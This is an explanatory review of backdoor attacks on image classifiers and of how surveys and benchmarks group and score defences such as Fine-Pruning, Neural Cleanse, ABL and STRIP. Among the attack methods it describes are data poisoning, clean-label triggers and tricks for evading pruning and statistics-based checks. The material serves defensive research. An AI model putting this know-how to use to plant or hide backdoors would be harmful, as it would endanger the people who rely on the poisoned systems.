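# Surveys and benchmarks of backdoor defences for image recognition

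## Backdoors in image classifiers and how their removal is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A backdoor is a hidden rule inside such a model. The model classifies ordinary pictures as usual, but it assigns any picture that contains a certain mark, the trigger, to a class that an attacker chose in advance, the target class. The first attacks of this kind on modern networks date from 2017 and the first defences from 2018. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers test such defences, covering 183 papers published up to 2025. Most of those papers report success, but on different attacks, datasets and networks, which makes their results hard to compare. This has led to a smaller literature of surveys, which classify the defences, and benchmarks, which run many of them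 under the same conditions.

### How a backdoor gets in

The standard example is a stop sign with a yellow sticker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a network that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the training pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, relabelled the copies as speed limits and trained the network on the mixture. Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers match the labels. Only the yellow square distinguished the relabelled stop signs from the others, so the network learned to rely on it.

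The backdoored model classified 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor. The team then put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The attack is dangerous because 89.3% is so close to 90.0%. A customer who checks the model on held-out pictures will find nothing wrong, because none of those pictures has the sticker. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues built 90 backdoored models, one for each pairing of a true digit with a different target digit. Their error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without a backdoor.

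*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two threat models by how much of the training process the attacker controls. Under data poisoning, the attacker can alter training images and perhaps their labels, and the victim then trains on them as usual. This model fits datasets scraped from the web or pooled from many contributors. Under outsourced training, the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over a finished model. The attacker can then also change the training objective or train the trigger and the classifier together.

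Outsourced training includes paid cloud services and free models that people download and adapt. Adapting a model does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored recogniser of American signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A model adapted from a recogniser without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

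Someone who receives a finished model has no poisoned dataset to inspect, so they are left with mitigation, which means removing the backdoor from the trained model while keeping its normal ability. Dunnett and colleagues assume that the defender has the model and a small set of trusted images, called the clean repair data, but no examples of the trigger.

### The attacks that recur in the comparisons

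Nine attacks recur across the benchmarks. Their triggers cover either a small patch (local) or the whole image (global), and are either the same for every image (fixed) or different for each one (image-dependent).

BadNets, named after the stop-sign paper, is the simplest of these attacks. The attacker stamps a small pattern, such as a 3×3-pixel white square, into the same corner of each poisoned picture. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Blended attack, in which the attacker faintly mixes a second image, often a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the whole picture. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Around 50 poisoned examples in a face-recognition set of about 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%.

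Fixed triggers like these can be faint to the eye and still easy for a machine to spot. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) measured how much of each picture consists of gradual changes (low frequencies) and how much of abrupt ones (high frequencies). Natural pictures consist mostly of gradual changes. The triggers they examined, including Blended, all left strong high-frequency traces, and a simple detector trained on such traces caught 98.5% of the triggered pictures. They then designed an attack with a smooth trigger that lacks those traces, which the benchmarks call LF, for low frequency. Filtering the high frequencies out of an existing trigger did not work well enough, so they searched for a smooth pattern that the network would still learn.

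SSBA, introduced by Li, Li and colleagues (2020) in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, gives each picture its own trigger. An encoder borrowed from steganography, the craft of hiding messages in images, adds a short text string to each picture as invisible noise that differs from picture to picture. The attacker still needs to change only the data.

In three further attacks, the attacker controls the training. One of them, Input-Aware (often shortened to IAB), uses a second network to generate a separate trigger for each picture. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained that network together with the classifier and taught the classifier to ignore triggers made for other pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the classifier gave the right class for 88.16% of pictures that carried another picture's trigger.

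*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image instead of adding anything to it. The method draws random displacements on a coarse grid, smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and shifts the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Nguyen and Tran also train the network on correctly labelled images warped in other ways, so that it responds only to the chosen warp. Without this step, the network responded to stray pixel-level artefacts, and an existing defence could expose it.

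*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of colour shades in an image. By default, it uses five bits per colour channel, which gives 32 levels instead of the standard 256, and dithering hides the resulting bands. When people had to tell altered traffic signs from originals, BppAttack fooled them 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while WaNet fooled them 30.9% of the time.

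The other two are clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters pictures but leaves their labels correct, so a person checking the dataset finds no mislabelled pictures. This makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the network can classify the poisoned pictures from their natural content and is less likely to learn the trigger.

SIG, also called Signal, relies on altering a large share of the target class. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add a faint wave of brightness to pictures of that class, or a gradual ramp for handwritten digits. With the digit 4 as target and a signal of constant strength, the attack succeeded 23% of the time when they altered a fifth of the 4s and 67% when they altered three tenths. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) alters far fewer pictures by computing a pattern that pushes them towards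 the interior of the target class, instead of using an arbitrary one. The attacker needs examples of only that class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, altering 0.05% of the training data gave a success rate of 85.81%, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks at the same ratio.

| Attack | Area changed | Trigger | Attacker controls | Labels of altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
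| BadNets | local | fixed | data | changed |
| Blended | global | fixed | data | changed |
| SIG | global | fixed | data | correct |
| LF | global | fixed | data | changed |
| SSBA | global | image-dependent | data | changed |
| Input-Aware | mostly local | image-dependent | training | changed |
| WaNet | global | fixed rule, image-dependent pixels | training | changed |
| BppAttack | global | fixed rule, image-dependent pixels | training | changed |
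| Narcissus | global | fixed | data | correct |

WaNet and BppAttack are hard to classify as static or dynamic. Dunnett and colleagues list both as dynamic, meaning image-dependent. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with a shared code library, lists both as sample-specific but static. The disagreement is over terminology, because WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but which pixels change, and by how much, depends on the image's content.

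When Li and colleagues introduced SSBA, they argued that the defences of the time succeeded mostly because all poisoned pictures shared one trigger, so a defender could look for a single pattern that flips any picture to the same class. Defences now fall into several families, not all of which depend on a shared trigger, but testing a method only on BadNets and Blended cannot show whether it works without one.

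Poisoning ratios also need care because papers define them differently. Li and colleagues and Abad and colleagues divide the number of altered pictures by the size of the whole training set. Dunnett and colleagues divide it by the number of clean pictures, which changes the figure only slightly, from 10% to 11.1% for example. For SIG, Barni and colleagues give the ratio as a share of the target class alone, so 30% of one digit is only about 3% of a ten-digit dataset.

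### Datasets and networks

The comparisons use six public datasets. Wu and colleagues trained models without backdoors on four of them, and the last column gives the accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18, a small residual network that the field uses most.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training pictures | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | objects and animals | 10 | 50,000 | 93.65% |
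| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | 98.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | objects and animals | 100 | 50,000 | 70.97% |
| Tiny ImageNet | varied photographs | 200 | 100,000 | 57.81% |
| ImageNet-1K | varied photographs | 1,000 | over 1 million | – |

The number of classes in a dataset limits how much of it a clean-label attack can poison, because such an attack can only alter pictures of the target class. As Abad and colleagues point out, poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100 amounts to 1% of the dataset. On ImageNet-1K the limit is about 0.1%, so a benchmark cannot test the clean-label attack Narcissus there at the 1% or 5% poisoning rates that are usual for other attacks.

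Most of the networks are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture, and later layers combine the results into larger shapes. VGG is a plain stack of such layers. ResNet adds shortcuts that let a signal skip layers, and DenseNet connects each layer to many later ones. EfficientNet and MobileNet are designed to use less computation, and ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network. The vision transformer, or ViT, instead cuts the picture into tiles and computes how each tile relates to all the others. Accuracy before any attack or defence varies considerably with the choice of network. On Tiny ImageNet, Wu and colleagues measured 44.94% for a VGG network and 76.98% for a ViT.

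### Three basic measures

Testing a repaired model takes two sets of pictures: ordinary test pictures, and the same kind of pictures with the trigger added.

Clean accuracy, which attack papers often call benign accuracy, is the share of ordinary pictures that the model classifies correctly. Because it is an average over all classes, it can change little even when accuracy in one class drops. The model with the yellow-square trigger classified 82.9% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the model without a backdoor, but their overall averages differed by less than one percentage point.

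The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to the target class. Dunnett and colleagues leave out pictures that already belong to the target class, because classifying them correctly is no evidence of a backdoor. If they were included, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on a dataset with ten equally sized classes.

Recovery accuracy, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to their true class. Unlike ASR, it shows whether the model classifies a triggered picture correctly when the attack fails.

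ASR and recovery accuracy cannot add up to more than 1, because the model gives each triggered picture only one class and, with target-class pictures excluded, that class cannot be both the true class and the target class. The sum can be less than 1, and the shortfall is the share of triggered pictures that the model puts in some third class. For example, a repair might stop the model from classifying stickered stop signs as speed limits, but the model might now classify many of them as warnings. The ASR would be close to zero, and the car would still not stop at those signs. Wu and colleagues therefore use the size of this shortfall to measure how well a defence restores the right answers.

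### Four composite scores

Three numbers before the repair and three after it are awkward to rank, so the benchmarks condense them. Wu and colleagues report two scores that run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The defence effectiveness rate (DER), which they took over from earlier work, combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

DER = [max(0, ASR before − ASR after) − max(0, clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after) + 1] / 2

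The robust improvement rate (RIR) is their own addition. It puts the gain in recovery accuracy in the place of the fall in ASR:

RIR = [max(0, recovery accuracy after − recovery accuracy before) − max(0, clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after) + 1] / 2

Dunnett and colleagues use two ratios for which 0 is the ideal, and report ASR separately. The accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) is the share of its clean accuracy that the model has lost. The recovery difference ratio (RDR) measures how far recovery accuracy after the repair falls short of the clean accuracy before it:

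ARR = (clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after) / clean accuracy before

RDR = (clean accuracy before − recovery accuracy after) / clean accuracy before

Dividing the accuracy loss by the original accuracy makes weak and strong models comparable. A loss of three percentage points gives an ARR of about 0.03 for a model that started at 93% and about 0.07 for one that started at 45%.

For example, a repair might lower clean accuracy from 93% to 90% and the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 5%, while raising recovery accuracy from 0% to 60%.

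- DER = (0.95 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.96
- RIR = (0.60 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.785
- ARR = (0.93 − 0.90) / 0.93 = 0.03
- RDR = (0.93 − 0.60) / 0.93 = 0.35

This repair is excellent by DER and ARR but mediocre by RDR, since the model's accuracy on triggered pictures is still about a third below its earlier accuracy on clean ones. All four figures are correct. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer for only 5% of triggered pictures, but it puts another 35% in a class that is neither correct nor the attacker's, and DER and ARR don't count those errors.

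A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5, because both differences are zero and the formula reduces to one half. Its RIR is also 0.5, its ARR is a perfect 0, and its RDR is 1. A DER of 0.6 or 0.7 is therefore not far above the score for no defence, though it looks respectable. The halving also makes defences look better at the upper end of the scale. If the repair in the example had left the ASR at 25%, so that one attack in four still worked, its DER would be 0.86.

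DER can rank a ruined model above an untouched one. If a repair makes the model give the same non-target answer for every picture, then with ten equally sized classes, clean accuracy drops from 93% to 10% and ASR from 100% to 0%. The DER is 0.585, higher than for doing nothing. RIR, at 0.14, and ARR, at 0.89, do better here.

DER also depends on how well the attack worked before the defence was applied. If a backdoor's ASR was only 40%, a defence that reduces it to zero with no loss of accuracy gets a DER of 0.7. An average DER over many attacks therefore partly reflects how many of those attacks had worked.

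## How surveys group the defences

The scores in the previous section compare a model before and after repair, but many defences don't repair a model. Some remove suspicious pictures from the training set, some change how the model learns, and some check each picture given to a finished model. Several surveys group these methods, variously by what the defence breaks, what the defender can access, when the defender acts, or which attack the defence counters. The grouping determines which methods appear next to each other in a table of results.

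### Defences that do not repair a finished model

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes Spectral Signatures, a 2018 method that cleans the training set. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the output of its last hidden layer for every picture, a list of numbers summarising what the network found in it. Within each class, the method finds the direction along which these lists vary most and scores each picture by its squared distance along that direction. Poisoned pictures tend to score higher because the network recognises them by the trigger and the others by their content. The defender discards the highest-scoring pictures in every class and trains a new model on the rest. The share discarded is 1.5 times a value the defender chooses, so a setting of 10% removes 15% of every class,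 including classes that contain no poisoned pictures.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), from 2021, aims to train a clean model on poisoned data. Networks usually learn a trigger faster than ordinary content, so early in training the poisoned pictures have an unusually low loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the labels. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that ABL sets the lowest-loss pictures aside and later reverses the learning on them, which breaks the link between trigger and target class. They warn that this can fail when the poisoning ratio is extremely low, or when the attacker designs poisoned pictures that the network learns no faster than clean ones.

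STRIP leaves the model as it is and checks incoming pictures. The defender blends each picture with a set of clean ones and looks at the model's class probabilities for every blend. Blends of two ordinary pictures give uncertain answers, while a triggered picture keeps producing the target class. STRIP measures the uncertainty as entropy, where p(k) is the probability the model gives to class k:

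H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

With ten classes, the entropy H is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class and about 2.3 when the probability is spread evenly. STRIP flags a picture if its average entropy over all the blends falls below a threshold. According to Guo and colleagues, 100 clean pictures are enough for high precision, but the check takes more than six times as long as an ordinary classification. STRIP also works only if the trigger still works when blended with another picture. This makes Input-Aware hard for STRIP to detect, because its classifier learns to ignore triggers made for other pictures.

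Input purification alters an incoming picture to destroy the trigger, so that the model can still classify the picture. Simple versions flip or rescale every picture. Februus, a more elaborate one, cuts out the region that most influenced the prediction and fills the gap using a generative network.

A recent case, *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026), blurs the whole picture and then restores it with a text-to-image model. To keep the restoration close to the original, a separate tagging model first extracts keywords and visual features from the unblurred picture. In one example, a trigger made the backdoored classifier label a church as a dog, but the tags still included "church" and "tower" and nothing about dogs. The defender needs a tagging model that the attacker has not compromised, but no clean pictures or access to the classifier. Yu and colleagues tested the defence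 against five attacks, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet but not SSBA or Input-Aware, so the results give little evidence of how well it handles triggers generated separately for each picture.

### Sorting by what the defence breaks

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey that was later extended, compares a backdoor to a lock and the trigger to its key. An attack needs a backdoor in the model, a trigger in the picture and a match between the two. A defence can remove any one of these, so the survey sorts defences into three paradigms and seven smaller groups.

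| What the defence removes | Group | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| the match | preprocessing | alters every picture before classification |
| the backdoor | model reconstruction | changes the suspect model directly |
| the backdoor | trigger synthesis | reconstructs the trigger, then suppresses its effect |
| the backdoor | model diagnosis | tests whether a model has a backdoor and rejects it if so |
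| the backdoor | poison suppression | weakens the effect of poisoned pictures during training |
| the backdoor | training-sample filtering | removes poisoned pictures from the training set |
| the trigger | test-sample filtering | screens incoming pictures |

This scheme is the most useful for understanding why a defence works and how an attacker might get around it. For instance, shrinking a picture works only if the backdoor is sensitive to the trigger's exact size or position, and an attacker can train the backdoor not to be.

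This grouping is less helpful for sorting methods for a test. Five of the seven groups fall under removing the backdoor, and they have little in common in practice. Model diagnosis counts as removal because the user then deploys only clean models, but it leaves the suspect model unchanged. Februus is also oddly placed. Li and colleagues list it under preprocessing, which disrupts the match between the trigger and the backdoor, but Februus cuts the trigger out of the image.

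All seven groups contain what the survey calls empirical defences, which are based on observations about known attacks. Certified defences form a separate class, with a mathematical guarantee that, under stated assumptions, no change to the input below a certain size can alter the prediction. All those in the survey adapt randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the data. In practice, certified defences are generally weaker than empirical ones because real attacks seldom satisfy the assumptions. However, later adaptive attacks got past almost all the empirical defences.

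### Sorting by access and by stage

Guo and colleagues begin with three people: Alice, who trains the model, Bob, who uses it, and Eve, who attacks it. If Eve only tampers with the data, Alice can search the training set for poisoned samples, and they classify such defences as training dataset level. If Eve trains the model herself, only Bob can defend against her. He can screen incoming images (the data level) or examine and alter the model (the model level). Some of Bob's methods need access to the model's weights, while others need only its outputs.

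The scheme helps users identify which methods they can use with what they have. It also shows that the levels differ in how fast a check must be. A data-level check has to be fast because it runs on every picture, and a self-driving car cannot wait for it. A model-level check runs only once, so it can take longer. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small trigger for each class in turn, took 5.2 hours on a face recogniser with 1,286 classes. A user may accept that delay before putting a model into service.

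Defences can also be grouped by when they act. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's life into five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. Pre-training here means preparing the data and the network before any training, not the general first round of training that the word often refers to. The survey also covers adversarial examples, which are pictures altered just enough to fool a model that has no backdoor, and attacks on the stored weights of a deployed model. Putting all three threats on one timeline helps show where protection against one leaves a model open to another. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples, may do nothing against poisoned data. The survey by Li and colleagues cites experiments in which adversarial training may have raised the risk of a backdoor.

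For each stage, Wu and colleagues state what the defender starts with and what the defence produces. After training, the defender has a model and perhaps some reserved data. Detection gives a yes-or-no answer, target-label prediction gives the class the attacker chose, and mitigation gives a clean model.

BackdoorBench uses this scheme without the deployment stage, which concerns attacks on weights. Wu and colleagues list 32 implemented defences, of which 5 act before training, 3 during it, 18 after it and 6 at inference. They also record each method's input, output and strategy, which matter more than its stage.

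Abad and colleagues use three stages, before, during and after training, and add three further axes:

- **Domain.** A defence examines the pictures themselves (input space), the network's internal representation of them (feature space) or the weights (parameter space).
- **Execution.** Online defences work while the system is running and usually face a time limit. Offline ones do not.
- **Task.** A defence finds malicious samples, detects a backdoor in a model, or removes one.

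The scheme of Abad and colleagues has no inference stage, but its online/offline axis makes up for this. BackdoorBench classes SCALE-UP, which checks incoming pictures, as an inference defence. Abad and colleagues give it the same stage and domain as Neural Cleanse, and distinguish the two only by labelling SCALE-UP "online". The axis is less clear for training defences. The review lists ABL as offline and CBD as online, although both train a model on poisoned data.

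### Sorting by attack, and dividing up mitigation

Abbasi and colleagues classify defences by the same five dimensions as attacks: the point at which the backdoor enters, the type of trigger, whether the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, how the network represents the backdoor, and the task, such as classification or object detection. This helps readers find defences against a particular kind of attack, such as clean-label attacks, and easily see which areas have little research.

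The drawback of this grouping is that most methods appear several times. Spectral Signatures is listed under data sanitisation, invisible triggers, dirty-label attacks (those that change the labels) and activation inspection. Listing a method under an attack also means only that it could plausibly counter that attack. ABL is among the clean-label defences, for example, but the survey has no experiments of its own to show how well it works against clean-label attacks.

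Dunnett and colleagues, by contrast, cover only mitigation, under the outsourced-training threat model. They divide 18 methods into eight that use pruning and ten that use fine-tuning. The pruning methods score parts of the network, learn a mask over them, or add something to the network to limit the backdoor. The fine-tuning methods unlearn a reconstructed trigger, use a modified form of ordinary fine-tuning, train the model to imitate another one (knowledge distillation), or use adversarial training.

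Only this scheme is detailed enough to distinguish between repair methods. It has no category for Spectral Signatures, ABL, STRIP or input purification.

### Four methods in six schemes

Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse, ABL and STRIP are a good test of the schemes because they differ so much. They are also well known, and according to Abad and colleagues, STRIP and Fine-Pruning are among the three defences that other papers most often use for comparison. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest of the network. Where a survey does not list a method, the table places it according to the survey's definitions.

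| Scheme | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | ABL | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | removes backdoor: model reconstruction | removes backdoor: trigger synthesis | removes backdoor: poison suppression | removes trigger: test-sample filtering |
| Guo and colleagues | model level: fine-tuning | model level: trigger reconstruction | not listed; implied: training dataset level | data level: input modification |
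| Wu and colleagues (BackdoorBench) | post-training | post-training | training; the text also names it under pre-training | inference and pre-training |
| Abbasi and colleagues | post-training repair; activation inspection | post-training repair; patch detection; activation inspection | training-time intervention; invisible triggers; clean-label defence | test-time filtering; transformation-aware defence |
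| Dunnett and colleagues | pruning | fine-tuning, with a note that it prunes | outside the scope | outside the scope |
| Abad and colleagues | not listed; implied: post-training, parameter space, offline | post-training, input space, offline | in-training, parameter space, offline | not listed; implied: post-training, input space, online |

Neural Cleanse is the hardest defence to group because it detects a backdoor, reconstructs a trigger and removes the backdoor. BackdoorBench marks it as doing all three. Dunnett and colleagues put it with the fine-tuning methods that unlearn a reconstructed trigger, but add in a footnote that it is really a pruning approach. Guo and colleagues describe the removal as fine-tuning, in which the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to 20% of the clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. The survey by Li and colleagues helps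 explain the difference, as it says that defenders commonly use a reconstructed trigger either to find neurons to prune or to retrain the model. "Neural Cleanse" in a results table may therefore refer to either repair, and a reader has to check which.

Fine-Pruning has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues class it as a fine-tuning method and Dunnett and colleagues as a pruning method, but it does both. The surveys also disagree on what data it needs. In one passage, Abbasi and colleagues write that it prunes neurons that are especially active on suspected triggered pictures, which a defender with only clean pictures could not do. Guo and colleagues and Li and colleagues both describe the version that looks for neurons inactive on clean pictures, which needs no triggered ones.

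The stage labels are the least consistent. Spectral Signatures is a pre-training defence in the 2023 survey by Wu and colleagues, a post-training defence in BackdoorBench and an in-training defence for Abad and colleagues. Each label is defensible, because the method cleans a dataset before the final training run, needs a model already trained on the poisoned data to do so, and is useful only to someone who controls training. BackdoorBench is itself inconsistent, since it lists SPECTRE, a refinement of Spectral Signatures, under pre-training. In these tables, "pre-training" often means before the model is retrained. The pre-training version of STRIP, for example, screens the training set but also takes a backdoored model as an input.

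### Which methods can fairly be compared

For a fair comparison, defences should start from the same materials and produce the same kind of result. Suppose a benchmark runs ABL and Fine-Pruning against the same BadNets attack and ranks them by attack success rate. ABL had the poisoned training images and control of the training, while Fine-Pruning had a finished model and some clean images. If ABL ranks higher, its access may be the reason.

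The ranking is useful only to readers who can choose between the defences it compares. The survey by Li and colleagues distinguishes users who take their data, their training or their finished model from someone else, and notes that a defence designed for the last case generally also works in the earlier ones, but not the other way round. Someone who trains on pictures from the web can use either ABL or Fine-Pruning, but someone who has downloaded a finished model cannot run ABL.

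Defences also differ in what they output, so they need different metrics. For methods that detect backdoored models or triggered pictures, Li and colleagues recommend precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious), recall (the share of malicious items that are flagged) and the F1-score, which combines the two. For methods that produce a model, they recommend clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR).

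The survey puts filters for training data with the second kind of defence, although they look like detectors. This grouping makes sense because a filter can discard many clean pictures and still lead to a good model. Suppose an attacker poisons 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and Spectral Signatures removes 15% of every class, or about 7,500 pictures. Even if it catches every poisoned picture, its precision is below 7%, which would be terrible for a detector. A new model trained on the remaining pictures could still be free of the backdoor and almost as accurate as before.

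Defences that act at inference either reject a suspicious picture or try to classify it correctly. STRIP can stop a stickered stop sign from being read as a speed limit, but the car then has no classification for the sign. Purification is supposed to produce the right label, so recovery accuracy is a natural measure for it. Applying that measure to STRIP requires deciding how to count rejected pictures. A benchmark that reports only attack success rate would not show this difference.

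The choice of task can also matter a great deal for Neural Cleanse. Abad and colleagues test it separately from the other defences, as a detector that has to identify ten poisoned models, while Dunnett and colleagues test it as a repair method. A good result in one test does not imply a good result in the other, but the two tasks are linked because the method needs the trigger found during detection to repair the model. If detection misses the backdoor, it has no trigger to use.

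The surveys by Li, Guo and Abbasi and their colleagues, and the 2023 survey by Wu and colleagues, cannot settle any of this because they contain no experiments. They take their performance figures from the original papers. In Guo and colleagues' tables, Fine-Pruning leaves an ASR of between 0 and 28.8%, and Neural Cleanse leaves one of between 0.57 and 5.7%. These figures do not establish that Neural Cleanse is better, because the two papers used three datasets each and shared only one, a collection of faces from YouTube.

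Benchmarks differ in whether they hold every defence to the same assumptions about attacker and defender. Dunnett and colleagues do, which means leaving out most kinds of defence. Abad and colleagues want broad coverage, so they let each defence keep its own assumptions and state that their experiments follow no single threat model. The stricter design is clearly better for choosing between two repair methods. The broader one can show that a whole type of defence fails on large datasets, which a study of mitigation alone could not show.

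Methods labelled "mitigation" are not always comparable either. Dunnett and colleagues count only four mitigation methods among the nine in the first version of BackdoorBench. In the current version, Wu and colleagues use the term more loosely and include Spectral Signatures and ABL, since both end with a model that should have no backdoor. Their post-training group is just as mixed. It includes CLP, a pruning method that needs only the model, several methods that also need clean pictures, and Spectral Signatures, which needs the poisoned training set. For someone with a downloaded model, the input column is therefore a better guide than the stage, because it shows that they can't use Spectral Signatures or, without trusted pictures, most of the other methods.

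## Methods that prune the model

Dunnett and colleagues survey eight pruning methods, which remove, weaken or limit the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. The methods differ mainly in how they find those parts.

In a convolutional network, the pruned parts are usually filters. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers called activations, which are high where the input matches the filter's pattern. Pruning a filter means setting its weights to zero, so that later layers no longer receive its signal. In many of the papers, "neuron" means a whole filter.

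### The hypothesis behind pruning

Dunnett and colleagues trace the idea of pruning to the BadNets paper, in which Gu and colleagues noticed that triggered pictures activated neurons that stayed inactive on clean ones. They suggested that a backdoored model extracts two sets of features, one for its normal task and one for the trigger, and that particular components handle one set or the other. If this is right, a defender can remove the components that handle the trigger and lose little accuracy.

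In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) treat a network's parameters θ as the union θc ∪ θb, where θc serves the clean task and θb serves the backdoor task. They argue that the two tasks are largely independent because an attack is designed to leave clean accuracy unchanged, but add that θc and θb may overlap. A filter in the overlap is a problem for any pruning method, because removing it lowers clean accuracy and keeping it preserves some of the backdoor.

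Pruning can work even when the backdoor and ordinary images share filters, as long as a few filters matter much more to the backdoor and the defender can identify them without seeing the trigger. The second condition is harder to meet, and each method uses a different sign to identify these filters.

| Method | Group | Sign of a backdoor filter | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | measured score | low activation on clean pictures | removes filters, then fine-tunes |
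| BNP | measured score | stored statistics do not match clean pictures | removes filters |
| CLP | measured score | weights that can strongly amplify a small change | removes filters |
| ANP | learned mask | small changes to its weights cause many errors | removes filters |
| AWM | learned mask | sensitivity to a pattern added to the pictures | weakens weights |
| RNP | learned mask | a low mask value when the model relearns its normal task | removes filters |
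| MM-BD | added parts | activations far above the clean range | caps activations |
| NPD | added parts | sensitivity to a trigger-like change in the picture | rescales channels |

### Pruning by a measured score

Fine-Pruning scores each filter by its average activation on clean images. The defender removes filters from the last convolutional layer, lowest score first, until accuracy on held-out clean images falls below a chosen limit. The defender then fine-tunes the pruned model.

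*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) found that pruning has roughly three phases. It first removes filters that are inactive on every picture, which changes nothing. It then removes filters that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) drops. Finally, it removes filters that ordinary pictures need, and clean accuracy falls. The defender cannot tell when the second phase ends, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger, and so has to use the fall in accuracy as the signal to stop. In the paper's tests, the ASR fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned.

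Pruning cut the ASR from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign recogniser. In both cases, pruning continued until clean accuracy had dropped by slightly more than 4%. The traffic-sign attack was easier because any wrong class counted as a success.

Fine-tuning alone did much worse on the traffic signs, leaving an ASR of 92.1%. Training changes a neuron's weights only if some training picture activates it. Clean pictures do not activate the backdoor neurons, so fine-tuning leaves those neurons unchanged. Pruning first and then fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 28.8%.

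The same paper also contains the first strong evidence against the separability hypothesis. Liu and colleagues designed an attack for an attacker who expects pruning:

1. Train a clean model.
2. Prune the neurons that are inactive on clean pictures.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data, so that it has to learn the backdoor with neurons that the normal task also uses.
4. Put the pruned neurons back as decoys, with their biases lowered so that they stay inactive.

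A defender who prunes this model removes the decoys first. On the face recogniser, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the ASR began to drop. So whether the clean and backdoor tasks use separate neurons depends partly on the attacker. Fine-tuning, the second step of Fine-Pruning, still removed this backdoor completely, because clean pictures activate the shared neurons, so training can change them.

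High activation is another plausible sign of a backdoor neuron. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that triggers sharply raise the peak activations in the last convolutional layer, and proposes pruning the most active neurons. The defender sets a threshold at the highest activation seen on clean pictures, then gradually lowers it. The paper's evidence came from a traffic-sign model with a small square trigger. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested the method against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and the ASR stayed above 88% for six of them.

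Their own method, BNP, uses a record that training leaves behind in the model. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel by its mean and standard deviation. During training these layers keep running averages of both values, and the finished model still contains them. If the training data included triggered pictures, the stored values for a backdoor filter describe a mixture of clean and triggered activations. The defender passes clean pictures through the model, measures the mean and standard deviation again, and compares the two pairs with a standard measure of how far apart two bell curves are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

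K = log(stored SD / clean SD) + [clean SD² + (clean mean − stored mean)²] / (2 × stored SD²) − 1/2

K is zero when the pairs match. Suppose a filter's activations average 0.1 on clean pictures and 0.6 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. If 10% of the training pictures had the trigger, the stored mean is 0.15, the stored standard deviation is about 0.18, and K is about 0.28. If only 1% had it, K is about 0.012. The filter responds to the trigger just as strongly at the lower poisoning ratio, but the trigger's effect on the stored statistics is much harder to tell from noise.

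An attacker who controls training can evade the defence more simply by replacing the stored values in the model file with clean ones and adjusting the layer's scale and shift to compensate. This removes the mismatch without changing the model's outputs. Every attacker has this option under the outsourced-training threat model.

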